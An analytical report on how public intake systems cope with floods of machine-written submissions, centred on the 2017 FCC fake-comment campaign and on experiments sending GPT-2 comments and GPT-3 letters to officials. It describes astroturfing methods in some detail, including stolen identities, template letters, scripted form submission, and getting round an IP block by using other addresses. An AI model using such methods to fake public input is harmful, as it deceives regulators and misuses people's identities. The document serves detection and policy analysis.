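# Stress testing public intake systems against floods of machine-generated submissions

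## How public intake systems work, and why cheap writing strains them

A public intake system is the channel, staff and rules an institution uses to accept and process written submissions from the public. Government agencies receive comments on proposed regulations, courts receive claims, magazines receive stories, scientific journals receive papers, freedom of information offices receive requests for official records, and regulators and ombudsmen receive complaints. Almost anyone may write to these institutions, and their staff eventually have to read what arrives.

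A system's review capacity is the number of submissions its staff can properly process in a given time. A flood is a rise in the number, length or complexity of submissions that strains this capacity. Floods occurred before chatbots existed. *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that the Environmental Protection Agency reported more than 4 million comments on a 2014 proposal about greenhouse gas emissions. But a letter campaign on that scale needed an organisation behind it. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, have removed much of that need since late 2022. One person with a grievance can now produce a ten-page legal argument in a minute, and thousands of people can do so in the same week without coordinating.

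### From receipt to reply

When a resident of an English town emails the council to ask what it spends on road repairs, a clerk records the email and checks that it meets the formal conditions of the Freedom of Information Act. Someone then reads it to work out which records the resident wants, and writes back to ask if the wording is unclear. Next, the council decides whether it holds the records and whether finding them would cost more than the legal limit. If the request is too broad, staff have to help the resident narrow it. After the council replies, a dissatisfied resident can ask for an internal review, which gives staff more to read.

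A request drafted by a chatbot goes through the same steps. In its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells public authorities that using AI does not in itself make a request invalid. Staff have told the ICO that such requests can be very long and repetitive, ask for more, and make it harder to tell what information the person wants. Some people also use AI to read and answer the authority's letters, so the follow-up correspondence grows too.

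Comments on proposed US regulations go through a similar process, but agencies don't have to reply to each commenter. Federal agencies propose about 3,700 rules a year, and the law generally requires them to invite comments and consider any significant ones when they draft the final rule. GAO found that they have no duty to verify commenters' identities. Some agencies post every copy of a duplicate comment, while one posts a single example with a count, so people who look at the docket (the file of documents on a rule) can easily misjudge how many people commented.

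*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on keeping review within capacity, gives reasons to doubt that the burden will shrink as AI learns to write better. It divides a reviewer's work into triage (deciding what kind of statement a passage is, and so which standard applies to it), judgment of the content, and response. Better models may make judgment quicker. But they do little for triage, because a general-purpose model can produce any kind of statement, and the work of responding grows with the number of submissions that deserve a response. For example, however well written a request for road-repair figures is, the council still has to find the figures.

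### Effort as a limit nobody set

Friction is the cost or effort of submitting something, such as a fee, a form, an identity check or the work of writing. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), the civic-technology organisation mySociety describes planning objections, letters to elected representatives, information requests and consultation responses as "rationed through friction". Some people who might otherwise take part don't, because the process looks slow or seems to require expertise.

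In many places nobody decided on this arrangement. Naito argues that patent applications and scientific papers took so long to draft that their number seldom exceeded what the institution could review, so prompt processing of everything could persist "without being chosen as a principle". *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, an essay on the site Schneier on Security, makes the same argument about magazines, newspapers, courts and legislatures. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), a survey of demand surges, likewise reports that the hardest-hit services had few limits on the length or number of submissions and had relied on the difficulty of submitting to keep people away.

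People write in when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, so when writing gets easier, people who had thought it not quite worth it start writing in. Schmitz and colleagues cite an example that didn't involve LLMs, in which reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. Chatbots make it easier to understand the rules as well as to draft a submission. They can also suggest writing in to people who hadn't thought of it, and mySociety gives the example "Would you like me to draft a complaint about this?"

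Some of the difficulty was intentional, however. Sam Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern states are built around processes that are hard to use, "often deliberately so", because difficulty limits demand. Schmitz and colleagues agree that some governments knowingly maintain such burdens. Whether the difficulty was intended probably depends on the system. A ministry may well have wanted a discouraging benefits form, but a short-story magazine is unlikely to have chosen the labour of writing a story as a way to limit submissions. Either way, the institution ends up with staff and budgets sized for low use. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for instance, bases its benefit budgets on historical take-up.

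Effort was never a fair filter, because wealthy people and companies could always hire someone to write for them. The essay on Schneier on Security presents AI that gives everyone else the same help as a benefit. But the filter did provide information, since a planning officer who received a hundred individually written objections could once infer that a hundred people had each spent part of an evening writing. mySociety warns that where institutions use volume as a proxy for strength of feeling, it will become less reliable as AI use grows.

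### More submissions, longer submissions and fakery

Complaints about AI-written submissions tend to conflate three problems that can occur separately. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

An office can fall behind when submissions increase, even if each one is short, honest and well founded. A rate limit, which caps how many submissions one person or account may make in a period, can help if a few people send most of the extra submissions, but it does little if a hundred thousand people each send one.

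Longer submissions take more work to review. Twenty pages of plausible legal argument can contain one page of substance, and the reader has to go through all twenty to find it. Schmitz and colleagues point out that a rate limit doesn't help with this, because submissions can get longer without increasing in number.

Fakery means sending a submission that misstates who sent it or what is true, for example by using a stolen name or an invented citation. An identity check would catch the stolen name but not the invented citation. Fakery does not require AI or a large number of submissions. Its main harm can be to the agency's decision, as when astroturfing (disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion) misleads the agency. Some senders are honest. A requester may unknowingly cite a case that a chatbot invented, and the ICO advises that such a request can still be valid.

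An earlier report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), classified comments differently. It separated mass comments, comments attributed to people who did not send them, and comments generated by software. That made sense when machine-written text was rare in rulemaking, but ordinary people now draft with chatbots, so whether a comment is computer-generated is a poor guide to whether it causes any trouble. The report already warned that agencies could find such comments hard to tell from human ones.

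### The arithmetic of a queue

A standard model from queueing theory makes the strain easier to see. Suppose submissions reach an office at random, at an average of $\lambda$ per week, and wait in a single line. The staff can finish an average of $\mu$ per week, with some cases taking longer than others. As long as $\lambda$ is smaller than $\mu$, the mean time from arrival to completion is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

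With a review capacity of 100 and 90 arrivals a week, $T$ is 0.1 week, or half a working day. With 99 arrivals it is a full week. Arrivals have risen by 10% and the mean time has risen tenfold, because what matters is the gap between capacity and arrivals, and the gap has shrunk from ten to one. An office that ran comfortably close to its limit for years can therefore get into difficulty after quite a small increase. (It would get there slowly. The formula gives a long-run average, and after a jump from 90 to 99 the queue would take years to settle at its new level.)

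If 120 cases arrive each week and the system can handle only 100, the average wait never levels off. The backlog grows by 20 cases a week and reaches 1,040 after a year, so someone who writes in at that point waits more than ten weeks.

Longer submissions reduce the number of cases the office can handle. Say it has 200 staff hours a week and an ordinary case takes two of them, which gives the capacity of 100. If longer submissions raise the average to two and a half hours, capacity falls to 80. The office could previously handle 90 arrivals a week, but now the same 90 add ten cases to the backlog each week. Naito's condition for proper review is $V \times L \le C$, where $V$ is the number of submissions, $L$ is the reviewer time each one needs, and $C$ is the reviewer time available. Here $V \times L$ is 90 times 2.5, or 225 hours, which exceeds the 200 available.

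Real offices are more complicated than this. Submissions arrive in bursts, some cases jump the line, and people work faster under pressure. The last of these matters most because it can hide the overload. When the load exceeds capacity, Naito notes, an institution either leaves some items unread or reads each one less thoroughly. Research on patent examiners cited by Naito found the second effect. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. A steady backlog is therefore weak evidence that an office is keeping up.

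Hiring more staff helps for a while. If the load grows by 30% a year, a rate Naito uses for illustration, doubling the staff postpones overload by 2.6 years. It would take data from a given office to know whether its load is growing that fast, and Naito describes the whole constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

### How widespread the floods are

The broadest evidence comes from a survey that Schmitz and colleagues published in August 2026. They use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, and the surge substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. The survey covers 13 areas of government, including benefits, tax, justice and public participation, in each of 12 countries. An LLM with web search suggested services to examine, further LLM calls gathered and criticised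 the evidence on them, and a human reviewer decided which cases to keep.

Each case had to meet three criteria:

- a plausible, specific mechanism by which AI could make submitting to that service cheaper;
- evidence, from official statements or another high-quality source, that demand had changed in a way the mechanism could produce (a rising volume series alone did not count);
- a government source, or a reputable secondary one such as an established news outlet, that attributed the change to AI.

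Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met the criteria, across 11 jurisdictions. The requirement for an explicit attribution to AI excluded the most candidates. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

In 87% of the cases, the mechanism was that AI made legally sophisticated text easy to generate. People had a chatbot write the document and then submitted it themselves, online or by post. The cases showed no sign yet of AI agents navigating government portals on their own. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). Both changes occurred in 42 cases, so only eight involved more requests without greater complexity. Going by these counts, the fall in $\mu$ deserves at least as much attention as the rise in $\lambda$.

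The authors acknowledge that the counts may partly reflect what officials can notice. A forty-page letter in chatbot prose stands out, but a short online form filled in by a machine looks like any other, so the survey could be missing floods of plain, brief requests.

Most cases involve ordinary users acting in good faith. Some involve people who deceive for personal gain, such as applicants in Brazil who supported disability benefit claims with AI-generated medical certificates. A few involve organised campaigns.

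Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the floods, and their method could not show that it did. A case can meet the third criterion if somebody credible blames AI, even if that person is wrong. Demand for public services also changes with policy and the economy, and some of the volume series they plot start rising before ChatGPT existed. Only 25 of the 84 cases have a volume series. Because the search collected only apparent floods, the cases cannot be compared with services that were equally exposed to AI but saw no surge, and they cannot be used to estimate how often floods occur in a country or type of service.

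According to the survey, anyone who rejects the AI explanation has to suppose that many sources, across countries and kinds of service, independently made the same mistake. This argument has some merit, but the sources are less independent than they look. Officials in different countries follow the same news about AI, and an office with a backlog has some reason to prefer an outside cause. The survey makes a good case that such floods are happening in a range of places, but we would need to study each surge more closely to learn how much of it is due to AI.

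### Deliberate and accidental tests

A stress test is a deliberate trial of how a system performs under more load or deception than usual. An unplanned flood of submissions can reveal some of the same things, because it strains the staff and rules, and the records may later show what failed.

In a deliberate test, the tester knows which submissions are fabricated, so someone who slips fifty into a pile can count how many the staff catch. Naito proposes a small version of this, in which an institution occasionally plants errors in its reviewers' work to see whether they are still checking carefully. A tester can also change one thing at a time, such as sending longer texts without sending more of them, and can stop when the damage starts. But the test takes staff time, may require deceiving the staff, and will usually be much smaller than the flood it imitates.

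An accidental test comes at full scale, from people with real motives, but nobody knows for certain which submissions were machine-written or fake. Any count of the ones staff caught leaves out those they missed and may include honest work that somebody misjudged. Other things change at the same time, so it can be hard to say what the load would have been without AI. The published record is also biased, because an institution that absorbed a flood without much trouble has little reason to write about it.

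## The 2017 net neutrality docket at the US Federal Communications Commission

In 2015, under President Obama, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, adopted net neutrality rules. These stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery of their content. Ajit Pai, the chairman under President Trump, wanted to repeal the rules, and in 2017 the FCC invited comments on a plan to do so. It received about 22 million, a record.

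New York's attorney general investigated the comments and published the findings in May 2021. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in the Associated Press story *New York Attorney General: broadband industry is behind fake FCC comments*. The broadband industry funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, in favour of repeal. One college student submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules. About 1.6 million more, also in favour of keeping them, came from senders the investigators never identified. Because the investigators had subpoenas, we know unusually well which submissions were fake.

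### Comments are not votes

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency invites comments on a proposed rule and must consider their substance. Marcum and Paine (2026), drawing on their experience of answering comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider volume. One letter that exposes an error in the agency's cost estimate can therefore carry more legal weight than a million copies of a petition.

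The FCC's position in 2017 was, in effect, that the 18 million fake comments did no harm. Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, asked it to postpone the vote so that the fake comments could be investigated. Hot Air's *NY Attorney General finds 82% of public comments on net neutrality were fake* (2021) reports that the FCC refused, saying that its chairman, Ajit Pai, hadn't relied on any of them. In December the commissioners voted three to two, along party lines, to repeal the rules.

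The previous round went much the same way, with the parties reversed. *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, BuzzFeed News's 2019 investigation of the docket, recounts that a conservative group claimed a "landslide" of comments against net neutrality in 2014. The commissioners then adopted net neutrality rules, also by three to two. The tallies seem unlikely to have influenced either vote.

But the people who paid for the comments evidently thought the numbers were worth having. Campaign documents obtained by investigators describe the aim as giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover". Law & Crime quotes an email in which an industry executive and former FCC chairman wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". On this evidence, the campaign was aimed at least as much at public debate as at the legal record. Agencies often publish their comment totals,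 so the figures for such a talking point are easy to find.

Fake submissions also harmed people in ways unrelated to the FCC's decision. One comment for repeal carried the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier. In 2018, two of the firms from the FCC campaign worked on a letter-writing drive in South Carolina. Gary Simrill, a state legislator there, received a form letter in a close friend's name, phoned him, and learned that the friend hadn't sent it. Simrill told BuzzFeed News that the episode had "poisoned the well" and that he now wondered whether emails from constituents were fake.

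### How the lead generators faked consent

The industry's money came through Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T and Comcast. It spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Most of the work went to lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details and sell them. On paper, the campaign worked like this:

1. A website offers visitors a reward, such as a gift card or a free trial, in return for their personal details. Beside the offer, it asks whether they would like to join the campaign against net neutrality. Marketers call this co-registration, and it was supposed to yield about 80% of the comments. Ordinary online advertisements would bring in the rest.
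2. Some visitors agree, and the lead generator records their names, addresses and consent.
3. The firm passes these records up a chain of contractors, and someone near the top attaches a text to each name and files the comments with the FCC.

Nearly all the lead generators failed to ask people for their consent, and most never ran the solicitation, according to the passages of the attorney general's report that Hot Air reproduces. They took names and addresses that they had bought or collected months or years earlier for unrelated purposes, and presented them as new recruits. Fluent, the largest supplier, was responsible for about 4.8 million comments. Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments From Stolen Identities* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the company "never asked a single person for their consent".

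Broadband for America hired the political strategist Ralph Reed, who hired a consultancy called Media Bridge. Media Bridge then hired LCX Digital, a small advertising agency in California, to find commenters. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. In fact, it had copied about 1.4 million names from records that hackers had stolen and posted online in 2016, as BuzzFeed News reported in *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. Most of the remaining 100,000 came from a batch that LCX had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

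With so many layers, each company could rely on the next one's word. Reed's lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the vendors had assured Reed's firm that they checked all names and addresses against public databases. Such a check confirms that a person exists, which is exactly what a stolen record is good for. It can't show that the person agreed to anything. (Whether the named senders had consented was again in dispute in the CiviClick campaigns against California's clean-air rules.)

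### One student with a name generator

The student, a 19-year-old studying computer science in California, used made-up identities rather than those of real people. The investigators found that the 7.7 million supposed commenters were random combinations of first names, surnames, street numbers, streets and cities, probably from a website called Fake Name Generator. TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021) adds that a disposable email service supplied the email addresses. BuzzFeed News had earlier reported nearly 8 million copies of one sentence, presumably the same batch, submitted under plausible names with streets that don't exist in the cities given.

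No single identity check would have dealt with both methods. Looking up names and addresses would have exposed the student's invented identities but passed most of the industry's comments. Emailed confirmation links would have gone to the people the lead generators were impersonating, many of whom would have ignored them or complained, but the student could probably have written a script to click the links in disposable inboxes.

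The student also used a couple of websites and some programming to submit nearly as many comments as a $4.2 million campaign. So well before LLMs, the effort of writing no longer limited anyone willing to send the same sentence over and over.

### Template text and how analysts exposed it

Repeated comments are easy to find. In May 2017, a few weeks into the comment period, the data scientist Jeffrey Fossett found 440,000 identical comments against the rules, almost 40% of all comments the FCC had received by then (Pressman, 2017, *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules*).

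Some of the campaigns disguised the repetition with a template, a form letter with blanks and several interchangeable phrases for each blank. If blank $i$ has $k_i$ options and there are $m$ blanks, the number of different letters is

$$N = k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_m.$$

*Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020), a paper from the Technology Policy Institute, gives a small example from the docket, a letter with six blanks that could be filled in $3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 4 = 1{,}440$ ways. Thirty blanks with two options each would give more than a billion letters, so a program could fill them at random a million times and seldom produce the same letter twice.

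Jeff Kao, another data scientist, found the largest such campaign and described his method in *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017), published by HackerNoon. He first merged exact duplicates, which reduced more than 22 million comments to 2,955,182 distinct texts. He then used language software that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and averaged the lists for all the words in each comment. Replacing a word with a synonym barely changes the average, so comments from the same template have similar averages even when few of their phrases match. A clustering algorithm then identified nearly 150 dense groups of similar comments.

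One group contained 1.3 million comments for repeal. Almost every one was worded differently, but all made the same argument in the same slightly stilted tone. When Kao lined up a few of them, he could easily see the slots where the wording varied. After he set aside all the duplicates and clusters, fewer than 800,000 comments were left, 3 to 4% of the docket.

These counts also give a rough estimate of the reading load. If a comment takes one minute to read and a staff member works 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 183 years to read the whole docket. Removing exact duplicates reduces that to 25 years, of which the disguised template could account for as many as eleven. Removing the clusters leaves less than seven. Software that matches only identical text can therefore remove most of the reading from an ordinary letter campaign, but it misses almost all the comments generated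 from a template with enough synonyms.

Kao also read a random sample of 1,000 from the remaining 800,000 comments and found only three clearly in favour of repeal. He therefore estimated that 99.7% of these "organic" comments supported net neutrality, with a 95% interval of 99.1% to 99.9%. The estimate describes people who cared enough to write their own comments, many perhaps at a television host's urging, and shouldn't be read as a poll of Americans. Kao disclosed that he had once clerked for an FCC commissioner who championed net neutrality.

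Template text is not proof of fraud. According to the Technology Policy Institute paper, a template comment is legitimate if a real person chose the words and signed it. Kao thought a spam campaign was only the most likely explanation. The proof came from the identities on the comments, and it depended on a record that the FCC's system happened to keep. Expecting heavy interest, the agency had let organisations upload comments in bulk through an account on the file-sharing service Box, which recorded who had uploaded what.

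BuzzFeed News obtained those records and ran samples of the email addresses through Have I Been Pwned, a website that shows whether an address has appeared in a known data breach. In one group of 1.9 million comments, which Media Bridge had uploaded and which included Kao's template letters, 94% of the addresses came up in the same breach. The company replied that a high match rate indicated valid data, since most Americans appear in some breach. But no other large uploader's comments overlapped with this breach by more than 50%. When reporters checked 100 of the comments by hand, they found the same pattern, down to a street address with underscores in place of spaces. Almost all of the other 6% reused names from the earlier FCC proceeding, where 99.9% of about 100,000 commenters had supposedly returned a year later to comment on an unrelated rule. Two years later, the attorney general's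 findings on LCX closely matched this reconstruction.

The security technologist Schneier (2021) wrote that the fraud was discovered because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make convincing fakes possible at scale. He seems right about the text, because an LLM can vary a comment's argument, tone and length as well as its synonyms. In 2019 an experimenter tried something like this on a Medicaid docket. Schneier is less clearly right about the fraud as a whole, because better prose would have hidden Kao's cluster but not the upload records, the stolen addresses or the contractors' files.

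### The crash that the FCC called an attack

On 7 May 2017 John Oliver, host of HBO's *Last Week Tonight*, told viewers to file comments in support of net neutrality and gave them links. The FCC's Electronic Comment Filing System became hard to reach that night and the next day. The agency's chief information officer told the commissioners that a small group had tried to tie up the server with a high-volume attack, according to Next TV's *FCC Report Finds HBO's Oliver-Incented Deluge Crashed Agency's Electronic Comment System*. For more than a year the FCC publicly maintained that it had suffered a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers send a server junk traffic until it stops responding.

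The FCC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, rejected this account in August 2018. Investigators found none of the usual signs of coordination, such as identical requests or large simultaneous waves. They also asked the FBI, which had no intelligence about an attack. The likely cause was a "flash crowd" of Oliver's viewers arriving at a badly designed system, according to passages quoted in PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen*. The inspector general also found that the FCC had given members of Congress false information about the FBI's advice, as Gizmodo reported in *Here's the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack*.

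Intake failed at the first step, before review, because the servers couldn't accept all the comments people were sending. The failure mostly affected genuine commenters. The FCC mistook a crowd of real viewers for an attack, while Media Bridge used a bulk channel to submit 1.9 million comments on behalf of people who hadn't agreed to send them.

### Penalties

Six firms settled with the attorney general, three in 2021 and three in 2023. Law & Crime reports the 2021 settlement amounts, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports the 2023 amounts. Dividing each payment by the number of fake comments attributed to the firm gives a rough price per comment.

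| Firm | Fake comments in the FCC docket | Payment | Per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3,700,000 | $0.77 |
| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $550,000 | about $2.20 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 | $0.46 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | $0.33 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | $0.02 |
| Ifficient | more than 840,000 | $85,000 | about $0.10 |

(The comments add up to more than 8.5 million, presumably because some firms were intermediaries and passed on responses that others in the table had fabricated.)

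The payments total about $5 million, somewhat more than the campaign cost, but they also settled claims over other work. The three firms that settled first had taken part in more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, and LCX had fabricated responses for some 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management. Two cents a comment is almost no deterrent. The 2021 settlements may matter more because they require the firms to change how they run future campaigns.

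The broadband companies that funded the campaign paid no penalty. Investigators found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. They did find that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. This outcome gives clients a reason to put several subcontractors between themselves and the people collecting names, because the distance makes them less likely to have direct knowledge of fraud.

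### Federal comment sites since 2017

In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It encouraged agencies to consider tools such as reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots, and software that groups duplicates, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021). It also asked agencies to tell the public which kinds of comment help them most. It suggested that campaigns could file one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of copies, as Next TV reported in *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. That would spare staff a lot of sorting and still show how many people had signed.

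The advocacy group Free Press objected, in *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, that the draft might still portray genuine mass comments as a disruption. A contributor to the Center for Progressive Reform has gone further, arguing that agencies should take mass expressions of public opinion more seriously than they do. Both positions are compatible with stopping fraud, but they differ on how an agency should handle a million honest form letters, which present law allows it to treat as one argument.

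The FCC has its own filing system, while more than 200 other federal agencies share Regulations.gov. The General Services Administration (GSA) relaunched that site in February 2021 with reCAPTCHA and a new bulk channel for authorised organisations. Organisations using the channel had to supply their address and tax number for checking, and certify that to the best of their knowledge the comments came from real people. GSA's developer documentation lists a limit of 50 requests a minute and 500 an hour. At one comment per request, LCX's 1.5 million comments would have taken 125 days of continuous uploading. However, one request could carry an attached file containing many people's comments, so the limit did not cap the number of comments.

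In August 2025 GSA closed the bulk channel to everyone except federal agencies with approved uses, according to an email quoted by Common Dreams. Public Citizen, in *Trump Quietly Removes Public Comment Tool*, protested that this made it much harder for individuals and small businesses to be heard. Campaigns that use Bonterra's software can instead send supporters to a page where they copy a prewritten comment, follow a link to Regulations.gov and paste it in themselves, according to the company's customer notice *EveryAction Regulations.gov Guided Copy Paste Workflow Now Available* (2026). This adds work for honest supporters and probably some for fraudsters, but it also removes the kind of record that let reporters trace the 2017 fakes to an uploader.

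The public form still accepts anonymous comments after a reCAPTCHA test, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. The test can slow down a script like the student's, but it can't verify that commenters use their own names. Duplicate-matching software has helped more with the reading load. One agency used it to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, according to a White House official quoted by ExecutiveGov.

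Congress has not yet settled how agencies should handle mass and computer-generated comments. The Comment Integrity and Management Act (2026), a House bill introduced in July, would give each agency a year to set a policy on posting and considering them. The House passed a similar bill in the previous Congress.

Meanwhile, inflating the comment count had become easier than faking comments. Until September 2026, the form on Regulations.gov asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, accepted any number up to 999,999, and added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*) tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and by the next day its count had gone from 310 to more than a million. They published the result in July, and GSA removed the question on 4 September, though they don't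 know whether their test was the reason. By then reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules as a measure of public interest, when the true count was about 164,000.

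## Experiments that sent machine-written text to officials

Jeff Kao could find the largest disguised campaign on the FCC docket because its comments were all variations on one letter. Two research projects then tested machine-written text that lacked this pattern. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, submitted about a thousand comments written by a language model to a federal docket. In 2020 the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed more than 32,000 letters to US state legislators, about half written by students and half by a model. Both models are long obsolete, so the results show how officials handled early, fairly clumsy machine text.

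### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid waiver

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A state that wants to depart from the federal rules must ask the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) for a waiver, and CMS invites public comments on the request. In autumn 2019 Idaho asked for a waiver to impose work requirements on recipients. Courts had already blocked similar waivers in three states, partly because officials had failed to consider relevant comments, so comments on Idaho's request had some legal weight.

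Weiss had spent the summer on Medicaid advocacy and had seen how hard campaigners worked to collect good comments, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)* (2020). He described his experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019). He used the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar waivers in 17 other states. The model produced 179,034 comments about Idaho. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 he found most coherent and relevant.

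A program entered 1,001 machine-written comments into the form on Medicaid.gov over four days in late October. The form had no CAPTCHA to keep out bots. After 897 comments, the site stopped loading on Weiss's computer. He couldn't tell whether CMS or a contractor that delivered the agency's web pages had blocked it. The remaining 104 comments came from other internet addresses and went through without trouble. All 1,001 appeared on the public docket, where they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments.

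To find out whether people could recognise the fakes, Weiss recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He used only the 108 who correctly classified at least five of six easy examples. Each judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 bot comments and 50 others from the same docket. On average they got 49.63% right (95% interval: 47.68% to 51.58%), about the same as random guessing.

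The raters labelled 31% of the bot comments as machine-written, but they also labelled 33% of the human comments that way. Deleting every comment they flagged would have removed a slightly larger share of the real comments than of the fake ones. The human comments they mislabelled often had typing errors, stray brackets or words in capitals. One contained the instruction "[Insert Comment Here]", probably left over from a campaign's form.

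CMS staff might have done better than the raters, who spent about 13.5 seconds on each comment and saw it in isolation. An official reading the whole docket might have noticed a thousand comments of similar length arriving within four days. Weiss had also discarded about half of the model's output before submitting anything, so his result applies to GPT-2 with a human editor, which a current model would hardly need.

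The comment period closed on Saturday 2 November. On Monday, Weiss told CMS what he had done and withdrew the comments. He sent the agency their identification numbers and submission times, and explained the short tags he had put at the end of each comment so that staff could check his list. CMS supported removing the comments, so officials probably never had to consider them, and the experiment can't show whether officials would have found them credible.

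Weiss's experiment also placed little load on CMS. At one minute per comment, the rate assumed earlier for the FCC docket, 1,001 comments take less than 17 hours to read. But if half of the model's output was usable, Weiss could have submitted about 86,000 comments, which would have taken one reader nearly nine months. He estimated that the whole exercise, apart from the survey, cost less than $100. Duplicate-matching software would have saved CMS little of that reading. Sorting the comments by argument would have helped more, because the model was trained on earlier dockets and mostly repeated their points.

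Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs as a quick, partial remedy. He also suggested sending a confirmation code to an email address or phone number, which would at least give investigators something to trace. He advised against blocking internet addresses because that might shut out campaign supporters who had gathered in one place, or Americans serving overseas. Latanya Sweeney, who edited the journal that published the study, told the Harvard Gazette that several groups in the federal government were making changes as a result. Regulations.gov, which is separate from the Medicaid site, added reCAPTCHA a year later, though others had also been urging it to do so.

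### Letters to 7,000 state legislators

Kreps and Kriner wanted to know whether a language model could distort what legislators believe their constituents want. Students from a political society at Cornell wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, policing, taxes, health and education. The researchers gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model, one letter for each of the 12 positions and had it generate 100 new letters per position (Blackwood 2023, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, Cornell's news service).

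In 2020, researchers used a program to send 32,398 emails to more than 7,100 legislators, four or five to each. They randomly assigned the letters, with roughly equal numbers written by students and GPT-3, and then counted replies. In their summary for Brookings, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they reasoned that a busy legislator wouldn't answer an obviously robotic or nonsensical message.

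Legislators replied to 17.3% of the students' letters and 15.4% of GPT-3's. Supposing about 16,200 letters of each type, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.173 \times 0.827}{16{,}200} + \frac{0.154 \times 0.846}{16{,}200}} \approx 0.004,$$

which puts the true gap somewhere between 1.1 and 2.7 percentage points. (This treats the emails as independent, which is only approximately right when several went to the same person.) The gap is therefore small but unlikely to be a fluke.

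The gap between the two reply rates also varied by issue. On gun control and health, the rates were virtually identical. On education, GPT-3 did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, it did worse, by about four points according to the researchers' Brookings summary. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives the gap on those three issues as two points, but the researchers' figure fits the overall result better, because three gaps near zero and three near four average about two.

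### What the small gap means

GPT-3's letters received eight replies for every nine that the students' letters received, or about one-ninth fewer. The difference is modest, but reply rates don't show how many readers believed what they read. They therefore support a weaker claim than the popular interpretation of the experiment, which appears in the headline of Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023).

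Reply rates can reveal a difference between the two types of letter only in offices that choose which letters to answer, and we don't know how many of those there were. Some offices presumably send a courteous reply to everyone, and others seldom reply to anyone, so their reply rates would be similar for both types even if staff could tell them apart perfectly. More than 80% of letters of both types went unanswered, and staff may have ignored a letter because they were suspicious of it or just because they had too many to answer.

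Another weakness of the comparison is that the students' letters were also fake. Their writers were at Cornell and couldn't have been constituents of 7,000 legislators. After the experiment, several legislators said they had disregarded emails whose senders didn't identify themselves as local, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Some knew their districts so well that an unfamiliar name was enough to deter them from replying. These defences would have worked equally well against both types of letter, so the difference in reply rates wouldn't reveal them. To compare fake letters with real ones, the researchers would have needed the reply rate for genuine constituents.

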